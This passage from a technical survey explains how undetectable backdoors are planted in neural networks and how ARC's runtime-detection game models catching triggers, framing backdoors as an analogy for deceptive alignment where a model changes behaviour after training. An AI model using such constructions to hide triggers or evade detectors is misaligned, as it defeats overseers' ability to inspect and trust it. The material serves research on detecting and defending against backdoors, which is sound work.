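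The obfuscated f and the obfuscated f* are therefore computationally indistinguishable, even to a defender who sees the complete programs.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that converts a network into a Boolean circuit, plants a backdoor with cryptographic tools, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. In principle, this gives white-box undetectability for a much broader class of networks, and for language models.

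The comparison between honest and backdoored models is less natural here, though, because the honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. A client who expected an ordinary network would be suspicious of either model. Goldwasser and colleagues had already judged that indistinguishability obfuscation would not by itself give white-box undetectability for natural training procedures. Such obfuscation is also far too slow to use on real networks, so this result shows that these backdoors are possible but does not make them a practical threat.

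### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

Developers normally train every layer of an image classifier, and nobody knows the probability distribution of the resulting weights. Two preprints from May 2026 try to extend white-box undetectability to such networks. Both build on another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and random weights. In that construction, the attacker draws the weights from a normal distribution with slightly more variance along a secret direction that has few nonzero entries. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input raises the hidden units' total activity, which can push the output past a threshold.

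To detect the backdoor, the defender would have to solve sparse PCA, which means deciding from samples of a d-dimensional normal distribution whether the variance is equal in all directions or larger along one unknown direction with only k nonzero entries. Someone who knows the direction can simply measure the variance along it. Without that knowledge, there are about 10^38 ways to choose which entries are nonzero when d = 512 and k = 22. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm does much better than guessing when the extra variance is small enough. This guarantee of undetectability is somewhat weaker than the one for random Fourier features. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the defender's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. An advantage of 1/log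 n, for instance, tends to zero too slowly to be negligible.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from a finished classifier and alter only its last, fully connected layers. In each of these layers they pick a random sparse direction and a small share of the weight columns, where a column holds all the weights that feed one output unit. They then replace each chosen column with

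original column + random noise + random coefficient × secret direction.

The added directions carry the signal of an optimised trigger from layer to layer until it reaches the attacker's target class. The noise, which the paper calls dither, hides these directions. The paper compares the backdoored model with a reference model that has the original columns plus noise alone. Subtracting the original columns from either model leaves normally distributed numbers, which have extra variance along a sparse direction only if the model is backdoored. Detecting that variance is the sparse PCA problem again, and the paper proves that telling the two models apart is at least as hard.

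Whether this amounts to undetectability depends on the reference model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that, under a condition on the original classifier's confidence, adding the noise changes none of its classifications. The reference model is then as clean as the original, so a sound detector must accept both it and the backdoored model that looks the same. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the reference model. This matters because a defender could reject every model with this kind of noise in its weights, which would cause false alarms on the reference models but hardly any on the models that honest developers publish. The theorem rules out a detector that accepts every clean model, but not one that works well on the models people release.

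On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Choudhary and colleagues report that the trigger produced the target class 99.5% of the time on a small convolutional network, 93.5% on a ResNet-18 and 99.6% on a Vision Transformer. Clean accuracy fell 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the baseline, compared with 0.17 points or less in the handwritten-digit attack, so ε must be at least 0.015 to 0.085. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 90% has a sampling error of about 0.3 points, so a defender who knew what accuracy to expect could notice even the smallest of these losses. This is consistent with the theorem, which only bounds the defender's advantage as the layers grow, but at these sizes the backdoor is easier to detect than one might expect from the proof.

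They also tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors that try to reconstruct the trigger. The three detectors' average distinguishing advantage was 0.12, equivalent to winning the static game 56% of the time, though this average could hide one detector that did better than the others. Neural Cleanse is also poorly suited to this attack. It looks for unusually small changes that alter the model's output, and measures their size by adding up the absolute changes to all the values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white has size 1. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is much harder to see but has size 96, so it may not stand out from the changes needed to alter a clean model's output. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that Neural Cleanse works well against patches and can miss triggers that are spread over the image.

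Eggen and colleagues choose the direction differently. They insert an extra linear layer just before the output, train the network, and record the layer's activity on images from a source class and a target class. They then fit a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activity, which gives the direction from the source class to the target class. They make this direction sparse by keeping only its largest entries, and stretch the layer's weights along it. The layer can then be merged into the output layer, so the finished network has the usual architecture. An optimised change to a source-class image moves the image's activity along this direction and into the target class. On this account, the attacker only has to amplify a direction that training has already created, rather than add a foreign structure to the network.

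The backdoor is conjectured to be white-box undetectable, but there is no proof. To detect it, the defender would have to decide which of two distributions a model's weights came from, without knowing either distribution. This is a plausible reason to expect detection to be hard, particularly without a clean copy of the model. The argument is weaker than a reduction, because nobody has shown that detecting the backdoor would also solve a problem that cryptographers have studied for years. The stretching argument also assumes that the weights are independent, which trained weights are not, so the altered layer only approximately has the intended distribution.

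The support is therefore empirical. Eggen and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on everyday photographs and biomedical images. They report that the backdoor had a consistently high success rate on triggered inputs and negligibly reduced accuracy on clean ones. They tried five defences, including Neural Cleanse, and none neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

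### A backdoor hidden even from unlimited computation

All the white-box results so far depend on limits to the defender's computation. Given enough time, a defender could search for the secret direction in the weights. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a construction in which even unlimited computation gives the defender little help. It applies to networks that satisfy three constraints:

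- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent standard normal numbers, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers, taken together as a function g, are bi-Lipschitz. This means that the distance between g(u) and g(v) is always at least α and at most β times the distance between u and v, for fixed positive numbers α and β.
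- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random matrices of this kind are often used to compress data because they approximately preserve distances. The constraint on the later layers is more restrictive, because it rules out any later layer that reduces the number of dimensions. This excludes most ordinary classifiers, which end with one output per class. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrate the backdoor on a network that turns images of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison.

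The key is a vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1. The attacker picks z first and then draws the rows of A from the normal distribution, subject to the condition that Az is extremely close to zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the model gives x and x + z almost the same output.

This is hard to detect because an honest matrix usually has such vectors too. Let κ be the largest value allowed for an entry of Az, relative to its typical size √n. A given z satisfies the condition for all m rows with probability roughly κ^m, and there are 2^n choices of z, so the expected number of suitable vectors is about 2^n·κ^m. This number reaches 1 when κ is about 2^(−n/m), and above that level an honest matrix normally has at least one suitable vector. The attacker's only advantage is knowing such a vector, and a defender with enough time to find one would still not learn whether the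 model has a backdoor.

The attacker's method slightly favours some matrices. It produces each matrix with a probability proportional to its probability under the honest distribution times its number of suitable vectors. If every matrix had the same number of suitable vectors, the honest and backdoored distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little between matrices, and deduce that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most Õ(√(m/n)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest advantage that any defender can have, even with unlimited computation.

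The defender can come close to this limit with a very simple test, which is to add up the squares of all the entries of A. For an honest matrix, the sum averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). For a backdoored one, it averages about mn − m, because each row has almost no component along z. The two averages differ by √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 1,000, this is 0.022, and the defender wins about 50.4% of the time. The clothing network has n = 784 and m = 256, which gives a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and the defender wins about 58% of the time. The guarantee is strong only for very large inputs and heavy compression. Even then, the defender's advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so a defender who received thousands of independently backdoored models from the same source could combine the evidence.

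### How much the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor is not much use to an attacker if anyone can do the same without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure what the key adds. Let δ₀ be the distance within which the key holder can bring the outputs for x and another input, whatever x is. Let δ₁ be a distance so small that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one pair of different inputs whose outputs are that close, except with negligible probability. The backdoor strength is

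δ₁ / δ₀,

and the backdoor is meaningful only if this is greater than 1. Assuming that certain lattice problems are hard, the paper proves a lower bound on the strength that grows like 2^(n/m), reduced by factors that depend on the sizes and number of the layers. For m = √n and a suitable depth, the strength grows exponentially in m.

The same comparison applies to the 2022 random Fourier features backdoor, with ordinary adversarial examples in place of colliding outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, report that its strength is less than one, so anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the backdoored model than the key provides. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but the example is weaker as an obstacle to certification. An efficient algorithm that finds such examples in backdoored models must find them almost as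 often in honest ones, since otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. The honest models are therefore not robust at that distance either. The general argument about certifiers still holds, but it needs a different training procedure to provide a robust model that looks the same as a backdoored one.

To test the strength of their backdoor, Bogdanov and colleagues planted keys in matrices with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30, then ran three algorithms that searched for an equally good vector without using the key. The keys gave Az a length of about 10^−10, while the best vectors the algorithms found gave lengths between 0.03 and 0.13, more than a hundred million times larger. However, these keys are far stronger than the undetectability theorem permits. For m = 30, the theorem requires κ to be around 2^(−100/30), or 0.1, while the experiment used a value near 10^−9. Keys this strong make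 matrices with a planted key statistically distinguishable from those without one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that only inefficient tests could tell them apart, but they have not proved it, so the undetectability of these stronger backdoors is still a conjecture.

The key also gives the attacker a different kind of control from the earlier backdoors. It makes inputs that should be far apart produce nearly the same output, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the output. This could do harm in a system that compares images, where an altered image might pass as a match for the original. But if x and all outputs very close to M(x) are harmless, then the output on x + z is harmless too, so the key cannot make the engineering assistant propose a doomsday device in answer to an ordinary request. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could gain stronger forms of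 control over such networks.

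## Detecting the trigger when it arrives

To use a backdoor, somebody has to send the trigger to the model, which gives the defender another chance to catch it. Nobody can produce a trigger for the RSA-2048 model in advance, but once a user types in a factor, the defender can recognise it with a single division. Similarly, a bank whose loan model contains a signature check can read the public key from the weights and test each incoming application for a valid signature.

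Christiano and colleagues study this task, runtime detection, in a paper that appeared at the 2025 Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference.

### The moves of the game

The functions in the game take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1. They all belong to a class F, such as all networks of a given design. The attacker knows the defender's method, and a referee makes the random choices.

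1. The attacker picks an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from F.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input x from D. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
5. The defender answers "accept" or "reject".

The backdoored function is ε-valid if it differs from f at x* and, on an input drawn from D, with probability at most ε.

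On heads, the defender wins by accepting. On tails, the defender wins by rejecting, and also wins automatically if f* is not ε-valid. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence, which may use random numbers, wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Written out in full, this means:

there is a defence such that, for every D and every f in F, the average over x* of the defence's lowest win probability against any f* in F is at least 1 − δ.

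The guarantee therefore holds for the worst-case D, f and f*, but only on average over triggers. A confidence of 99% means the defender loses at most 1% of games. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the defence raises a false alarm on at most 2% of ordinary inputs and misses at most 2% of triggers.

The defender sees the function's full description, the input and the function's output on it, and knows ε and δ. The defender can also request random inputs from D, labelled by the same function. If that function is f*, up to a fraction ε of the labels will differ from those f would give. The defender could compute these labels from the function's description, so the examples are useful mainly for learning about D. The defender never sees both f and f*, because comparing their outputs on the given input would reveal whether it is the trigger.

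Real models rarely output a single bit. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's post introducing the paper, suggests reading a longer output one bit at a time and perhaps ignoring unimportant bits, such as differences in phrasing. For functions with numerical outputs, Christiano and colleagues propose a different version of ε-validity, in which the average squared difference between f and f* must be at most ε, but the two must differ by at least 1 on the trigger.

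### A game with threshold functions

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and the attacker picks the threshold function with cut-off 500, which outputs 1 for inputs of 500 or more. Let ε be 0.01, so f* may differ from f on at most 10 numbers.

If the referee draws 730 as the trigger, the attacker must move the cut-off above 730 to change the output there. That would change the output on 231 numbers, far more than the rules allow. The attacker can produce an ε-valid f* only if the trigger lies between 490 and 509, which happens 2% of the time. A defender who always accepts therefore wins every game on heads and 98% of games on tails, or 99% overall.

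The same defence works for any cut-off and any D. The usable triggers lie in two intervals, one on each side of the cut-off, and each interval has probability at most ε. A defender who always accepts therefore wins with probability at least 1 − ε. The defender wins without detecting anything, because the attacker can't use most of the triggers the referee draws.

### Why the attacker may not pick the trigger

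The definition of ε-valid is symmetric, so if f* is an ε-valid backdoored version of f with trigger x*, then f is also an ε-valid backdoored version of f* with the same trigger. An attacker who could pick the trigger would find two functions that agree on most inputs, choose an input where they disagree as the trigger, and use either function as the original. ARC concludes that in general the defender could then do no better than chance.

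The defender also sees the input, so to leave no clue, the attacker needs a trigger that looks like an ordinary draw from D and has no visible connection with f*. This is impossible for some function classes. For threshold functions, at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs lie between a valid trigger and the cut-off of f*. The defender can reject every input that close to the cut-off, which catches all the triggers and causes false alarms on at most a fraction 2ε of ordinary inputs. With ε = 0.01, the defender wins about 99% of the time, even if the attacker picks everything.

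### Why the attacker must pick f first

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the attacker can hide the connection completely. An indicator function outputs 1 on one input and 0 on all others. No indicator function outputs 1 on two different inputs, so the class has VC dimension 1, the same as threshold functions.

Suppose the inputs are the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, all equally likely, and the rules are changed so that the attacker sees the trigger x* before picking f. The attacker makes x* the special input of f and gives f* a special input x′ drawn at random. On the trigger, f outputs 1 and f* outputs 0. The only other input on which they disagree is x′, so f* is ε-valid for any ε of at least 2/1,024.

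On heads, the defender receives an indicator function with a random special input, and an unrelated random input. On tails, the defender receives the same kind of pair, since x′ and x* are both random and unrelated. To make the match exact, if x′ happens to equal x*, the attacker leaves f* as it is and gives f a different special input. The two cases then have identical distributions, so no defender can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computation.

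Christiano and colleagues call this "existing backdoor removal", because the odd behaviour was in f and the attacker removed it. An attacker who picks the trigger can do the same by privately drawing x* from D before choosing f.

Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose the special input of f, call it a, before the referee draws the trigger x*. In 1,023 of 1,024 cases x* is not a, so f outputs 0 on x* and f* must output 1. The only indicator function that does this is the one whose special input is x*. A defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 will therefore catch f*. This defence fails on heads if the random input is a, and on tails if the trigger is a, so it wins with probability 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. Under the changed order of moves, no defence could beat 50%.

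The attacker might pick a less even D, in which the input a is common. The defender can then reject only if the output is 1 and the input has probability at most ε. This defence wins with probability at least 1 − ε for every D.

### What the other rules do

Without the condition that f and f* disagree on the trigger, the attacker could set f* equal to f, and there would be nothing to detect. Without the bound ε, the attacker could choose a D that always produces the same input, pick that input's label in f at random and flip it in f*. A defender who sees only one of the two functions could not tell whether its label was the original. How small ε must be depends on the VC dimension of the class.

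Requiring f* to belong to F matters less than it might seem, because an attacker who left the class would often reveal the backdoor. For example, a threshold function with one flipped output is no longer a threshold function.

ARC describes the attacker's control of f and D as a worst-case assumption. In deceptive alignment nobody chooses either maliciously, but the defender may know too little about them to assume anything more favourable. A defence that wins this game therefore needs no prior knowledge of the data or of what the clean model should look like. The game also lets the attacker pick f* outright, which many real attackers can't do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that an attacker who poisons the training data never chooses the function directly.

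### Why flagging an input is easier than inspecting a model

A defender who can tell f* from f by inspection can win the runtime game without looking at the input. Runtime detection is therefore never harder than static detection with the same f and f*, and it can be much easier.

The indicator functions show how much seeing the input can help the defender. Suppose the attacker picks the special input of f at random. Under the game's rules, the special input of f* is random too, so f and f* individually have the same distribution. A defender who sees only the function therefore can't do better than chance, even with unlimited computation. A defender who also sees the input wins 99.9% of the time by checking whether the function outputs 1 on it.

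This is also why the statically undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues do not settle whether a defender can win the runtime game. Some backdoors also defeat efficient runtime detection, but showing this requires a separate proof.

### When a flag is enough

Christiano and colleagues consider runtime detection sufficient when the attacker can modify the model only once. They compare it to letting the defender modify the model after the attacker has finished, since the model and detector together act as a new model. If the attacker could make further changes, the detector would be a target.

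The defender also needs a safe way to handle a flagged input. If the function has only two outputs, a correct flag is enough to recover the right answer, since f must give the output that f* did not. If the function classifies ten digits, a correct flag shows that the output is wrong but not which digit is right. A bank can pass a flagged loan application to an employee. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) discusses a vehicle that meets a road sign carrying a trigger. The vehicle can't ignore the sign or stop to run a computationally demanding defence, so it needs a corrected reading immediately.

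False alarms create work even where a fallback exists. A defence with 99% confidence may flag up to 2% of ordinary inputs, so a bank that receives a million applications might have to review about 20,000 by hand. If only ten of the million contained triggers, nearly all the flags would be false alarms.

Flagging an input also leaves the backdoor in the network. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, makes this point about runtime monitoring in general and recommends combining it with measures taken before release. Without such measures, the defender has to run the detector on every input for as long as the model is in use, and each trigger it misses takes effect.

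### The objection that real triggers are not random

Attackers normally choose their triggers rather than drawing them at random from D, as Gu and colleagues did with the corner pixel. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a language model that responds to a password known only to the attacker. In deceptive alignment, the trigger would be some sign that training is over, which is not a random draw from D either.

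A defender can do well on average over random triggers and still fail every time on particular ones. The defender who always accepts wins the threshold game 99% of the time, but an attacker who could pick the trigger would choose one of the 20 numbers next to the cut-off and succeed every time. The defender who rejects whenever an indicator function outputs 1 has the same problem, because the attacker could choose the special input of f as the trigger.

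The game does not cover triggers that D never produces. *Where did D go?*, a forum post criticising ARC's later work on rare catastrophes, describes a system whose sensors report three significant figures during tests and four in use. A backdoor could respond to the fourth figure. If D describes the test inputs, the referee would never draw such a trigger, so a high win probability would give no assurance about it.

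Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the random trigger is the flaw in their analogy with deceptive alignment. They accept it because something has to break the symmetry between f and f*. In a deceptively aligned model, f* is distinguished by its internal reasoning, such as how it works out whether it is still in training, and nobody has a good formal description of that. ARC calls the random trigger a "much simpler proxy". An unrestricted attacker would always win, and any particular restriction may be unrealistic, so the choice is between imperfect games. This one has a short definition and still allows both players a variety of strategies. ARC also suggests other restrictions that could replace the random trigger.

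The assumption that the trigger is a random draw from D is more natural when circumstances fix the input the attacker cares about. Suppose a criminal tampers with the face recognition system at a border gate to let one particular associate through. The trigger is an ordinary photograph of that person, and the criminal cannot swap it for an input that would be easier to hide in the network. If the associate's face has no special connection with the original model, treating it as a random draw from D is a reasonable approximation. The approximation is no longer reasonable if the criminal can choose among a thousand associates and send the one the detector is most likely to miss.

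## What a defender with unlimited computation can do

Threshold functions and indicator functions both have VC dimension 1. For each class, a defender can win the runtime game almost every time with a simple rule, but the rule exploits a peculiarity of that class. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computation has a method that works for every class, and that its success depends on the VC dimension and ε.

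Write d for the VC dimension of the class F. Their Theorem 4.1 puts the highest confidence with which F is ε-defendable at

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)).

Here Θ(d·ε) means a quantity that stays between two fixed multiples of d·ε once d is large. No defence can guarantee a win probability above the larger of 1 − ½(d − 1)ε and 1/2, which a defender can always get by tossing a coin. One defence guarantees at least 1 − 15dε. The best guarantee therefore approaches 100% exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

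### How the attacker limits every defence

The attacker starts from a set S of d inputs that the class F shatters. For each labelling of S, the attacker picks one function in F that produces it, and uses only these functions.

Let s be one input in S. The attacker chooses a distribution D that gives probability ε to each of the other d − 1 inputs and the remaining probability to s. If (d − 1)ε is more than 1, D instead divides all the probability equally among those d − 1 inputs. The attacker labels s with 0, chooses each of the other labels by a fair coin toss, and takes the function that matches these labels as f.

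When the referee draws a trigger x* other than s, the attacker flips the label of x*, keeps the other labels on S, and chooses the function f* that matches these labels. This function differs from f on a single input of probability at most ε, so it is ε-valid. When the referee draws s, the attacker gives up and sets f* equal to f.

Suppose d = 3, the inputs are a, b and s, and the defender receives the input a and a function that labels a with 1 and b with 0. Either the coins gave 1 and 0 and a is an ordinary input, or the coins gave 0 and 0 and the attacker flipped the label of a. Both are equally likely, so the defender can only guess, however long they study the weights. The same is true for any d, because turning over one of several fair coins leaves them all fair.

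A defender who knows this attack accepts when the input is s, and is always right to do so. Another input arrives with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender then wins half the time, so the win probability is at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001, the 99 other inputs have a total probability of 9.9%, and no defence can guarantee a win probability above about 95%.

The attacker must choose f deterministically. But if a defence wins at most 95% of the time on average over all the labellings, it wins at most 95% of the time on at least one of them. The attacker knows the defence, so it can choose that labelling.

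### Predicting a label from examples

The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′. If the defender knew f(x′), the label that the original function f gives this input, it could tell whether x′ is a trigger by checking whether f′(x′) differs from f(x′). The defender doesn't have f, but it can label random inputs with f′, which nearly always agrees with f, and predict f(x′) from those examples.

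*Predicting 0, 1-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1988) gives a method that takes m − 1 random examples of any function in the class and predicts the function's label on one more random input, with an error probability of at most d/m.

The method lists every labelling of the m inputs that some function in F can produce, and joins two labellings with an arrow if they differ on exactly one input. When the learner knows every label but one, at most two labellings are still possible. If there are two, an arrow joins them, and the learner predicts the labelling it points to. So if the true labelling is L, the learner makes a mistake only on inputs whose arrow points away from L. For a class of VC dimension d, the method can choose the arrows' directions so that each labelling has at most d arrows pointing away from it. All m inputs are random draws from D,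 so the one with the missing label is equally likely to be any of them, and the chance of a mistake is at most d/m.

For threshold functions and the inputs 10, 20 and 30, the possible labellings are 111, 011, 001 and 000. They form a chain, and all the arrows can point to the right. Suppose the true labelling is 011. If the middle label is missing, the candidates are 011 and 001, and the learner wrongly predicts 0. If the first label is missing, the candidates are 111 and 011, and it correctly predicts 0. If the last label is missing, 011 is the only candidate, so the learner is right again. The learner makes one mistake in three predictions, which matches d/m = 1/3.

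A better predictor would not help much. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proves that the bound d/m is the best possible, up to a factor that tends to 1. This bound holds on average over samples. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) showed in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* that the one-inclusion graph algorithm does not always achieve the best high-probability bound, but the defence needs only the average bound.

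### Learning and voting

The defence, whose proof Christiano and colleagues adapt from one that Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, gave for attackers who tamper with training data, has four steps:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and label them with f′.
2. Predict the label of x′ from these examples.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh inputs until there are r predictions.
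4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′), and accept otherwise.

ARC calls this "distillation plus ensembling". Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an old one, and ensembling means combining the answers of several models.

On heads, f′ is the original function, and each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, so the average share of wrong votes is also at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. A false alarm happens when more than half of the votes are wrong, which has probability at most 2d/m.

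On tails, the examples come from f*, and a vote can also be wrong because its sample is contaminated, meaning it contains an input on which f and f* differ. The proof counts every contaminated vote as wrong. The defender loses only if at least half the votes are wrong, which requires that at least a quarter are contaminated or at least a quarter are wrong because of ordinary prediction errors.

Each of the m − 1 examples has probability at most ε of being one that the attacker changed, so a sample is contaminated with probability at most (m − 1)ε. Christiano and colleagues take m to be the first whole number above 1/(5ε), which keeps this at or below 1/5. The samples are independent, so the contaminated share of a large number of votes will be close to its average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials strays from its expected value, bounds the probability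 that contamination reaches a quarter of the votes by

exp(−2·(1/4 − 1/5)²·r) = exp(−r/200).

By Markov's inequality, ordinary prediction errors spoil a quarter of the votes with probability at most 4d/m. Heads and tails each have probability 1/2, so the defender's overall chance of losing is at most

½·(2d/m) + ½·(4d/m + exp(−r/200)) = 3d/m + ½·exp(−r/200).

Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), the term 3d/m is less than 15dε. With enough votes, the whole sum is also below 15dε, which completes the proof.

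### How many examples each vote should use

A larger sample makes the prediction better but is more likely to include an input that the attacker changed. For d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the two risks for a single vote are:

| m | Prediction error, at most | Chance of contamination, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 200,000 | 0.05% | 18% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.005% | 86% |

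A defender with only one vote would do best with m around 10,000. This defender could lose up to 1% of games on heads and 2% on tails, or 1.5% overall. In general, the loss with a single vote is on the order of √(dε), which is much larger than dε when dε is small.

Voting works as long as most samples are clean, so the defender can use 200,000 examples per vote even if 18% of the samples are contaminated. With two million examples per vote, most samples could be contaminated. The backdoored function f* belongs to the class F, so a learner that sees enough of its labels will learn the backdoor too and agree with f* on the trigger.

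Voting helps much less against ordinary prediction errors than against contamination, because every vote concerns the same input x′. An input right next to the cut-off of a threshold function is hard to predict from any sample of moderate size, and a thousand learners may get it wrong for the same reason. Contamination depends on which examples are in a sample, and each vote uses a new sample. The proof can therefore use Hoeffding's inequality for contamination but only Markov's for prediction errors. Adding votes brings exp(−r/200) as close to zero as the defender wants but doesn't change 3d/m.

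### The cost and reach of the guarantee

For d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the rule gives m = 200,001, so 3d/m is 0.15%. The voting term is 0.34% with 1,000 votes and 0.002% with 2,000, so with 2,000 votes the defender wins at least 99.84% of games. The guarantee allows false alarms on at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs and misses on about 0.2% of triggers.

Each vote uses 200,000 examples, so the defender labels 400 million inputs to judge a single input. If f′ is backdoored, the attacker may have changed up to 400 of those labels. On average they contaminate about 360 of the 2,000 votes, well short of the 1,000 wrong votes needed to defeat the defence.

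Getting the examples is much easier than doing the computation. For a class of VC dimension 100, 200,001 inputs can have about 10^372 possible labellings, and the prediction method has to place arrows between them. The theorem therefore describes what the defender's information permits, whether or not anyone could carry out the computation.

The guarantee weakens as ε grows. With d = 100, it is 98.5% at ε = 10⁻⁵, 85% at ε = 10⁻⁴, and 50%, no better than a coin toss, at ε = 1/3,000. At that last value, the attack on the shattered set shows only that no defence can guarantee more than about 98%, and the theorem doesn't determine where between 50% and 98% the best defender falls. The attack doesn't force the defender down to 50% until ε = 1/99. The factor of 15 is partly a convenience of the proof. A defender who let the contamination rate come close to a quarter could use an m of about 1/(4ε),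 which would lower the factor to about 12 but require many more votes.

ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a class of VC dimension one million, the guarantee is better than chance only if ε is below 1 in 30 million, and real backdoors may or may not be that rare. ARC adds that bounds based on VC dimension are known to be weak for neural networks. If a network learns from fewer examples than the theory suggests, a defence that works by learning should do better than its guarantee.

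The defence only runs f′ on random inputs and on x′, without using the model's weights. For a class with d ≥ 2, its chance of losing is within a constant factor of the best that any defence can guarantee, even with white-box access. So in the worst case, seeing the weights lets a defender with unlimited computation reduce its chance of losing by at most that factor.

The proof uses the random choice of the trigger only once, to show that the predictor is wrong on x* with probability at most d/m. This bound holds because x* is a fresh draw from D, independent of f. It fails in existing backdoor removal, where the attacker makes the trigger the special input of f. The learners would then see labels that are nearly all 0 and predict 0 on x*. Since f* also outputs 0 there, the defender would accept the trigger.

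### Sampling a function near the given one

ARC describes learning and voting as a form of regularization, which means favouring simple or typical functions over unusual ones. When ε is small compared with 1/d, a valid f* must be unusual for its class, and the defence replaces it with a similar but more typical function. Christiano and colleagues show that another kind of regularization works almost as well without training on samples.

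Let |h − f| be the probability that h and f differ on a random input from D. The defender first chooses a prior P, which gives every function in F a weight before the defender has seen the model. After receiving f′, the defender reweights the functions by their distance from it:

Q_f′(h) is proportional to P(h)·exp(−m·|h − f′|).

This distribution is called the Boltzmann posterior, after the formula in physics in which states become exponentially less likely as their energy rises. A larger m concentrates the distribution more tightly around f′. We can also think of m as a number of examples, because exp(−m·|h − f′|) is roughly the probability that h and f′ agree on m random inputs. The defender draws one function h from Q_f′, accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′), and rejects otherwise.

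In the earlier threshold game, the inputs were the numbers from 1 to 1,000, f had its cut-off at 500, and ε was 0.01. With equal prior weights and m = 100, a cut-off's weight falls by a factor of e for every 10 numbers between it and the given cut-off. If the defender receives f, the cut-off it draws is within 50 of 500 about 99% of the time. The drawn function almost never disagrees with f about an input such as 730, and the defender raises a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary inputs.

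If the trigger is 495, the attacker can move the cut-off to 490. The drawn function then exposes the trigger, by giving 495 its original label, only 29% of the time. But only 2% of triggers are usable, so the defender still wins at least 98% of games on tails and about 98.5% overall.

### Why the attacker cannot steer the sample

The defence works if a function drawn from Q_f′ usually gives x′ the same label as f does. Suppose the defender could draw h from Q_f, the distribution centred on the original function f. Whether or not x′ is a trigger, it is a random draw from D that is independent of h. The probability that h and f disagree on x′ is then the average distance between f and a function drawn from Q_f.

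On tails the defender draws from Q_f* instead, and the attacker chose f* with x* in mind. But f* is within ε of f, so the distance from any h to f* differs from its distance to f by at most ε. This changes the factor exp(−m·|h − f′|) by at most exp(mε). The weights must also add up to 1, and that correction changes by at most exp(mε) as well. So for every h,

Q_f*(h) ≤ exp(2mε)·Q_f(h).

No function becomes more than exp(2mε) times as likely as it was under Q_f, however the attacker tailors f* to the trigger. The probability that the drawn function gives x′ the wrong label is therefore at most exp(2mε) times the average distance from f under Q_f.

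As with learning and voting, the defender has to choose m small enough to make the distribution insensitive to the backdoor, but large enough to keep the drawn functions close to f. Christiano and colleagues set m = 1/ε, so the attacker can increase the probability of a wrong label by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

### The logarithmic factor

The drawn function will be close to f only if the prior gives enough weight to functions near f. Christiano and colleagues construct such a prior without knowing f. They draw m random inputs, choose uniformly at random among the labellings that F allows on them, and take any function in F that produces the chosen labelling. A class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most about (m/d)^d ways, up to a constant inside the brackets, so the labelling that f produces is chosen with probability at least about (d/m)^d. When m is large, a function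 that agrees with f on all m inputs is usually close to f overall.

Functions near f therefore start with a small but definite share of the prior. A function at distance t loses weight by a factor exp(−mt), so functions near f dominate once mt is well above d·log(m/d). The average distance is then at most a constant times (d/m)·log(m/d). With m = 1/ε, the defender's confidence is at least

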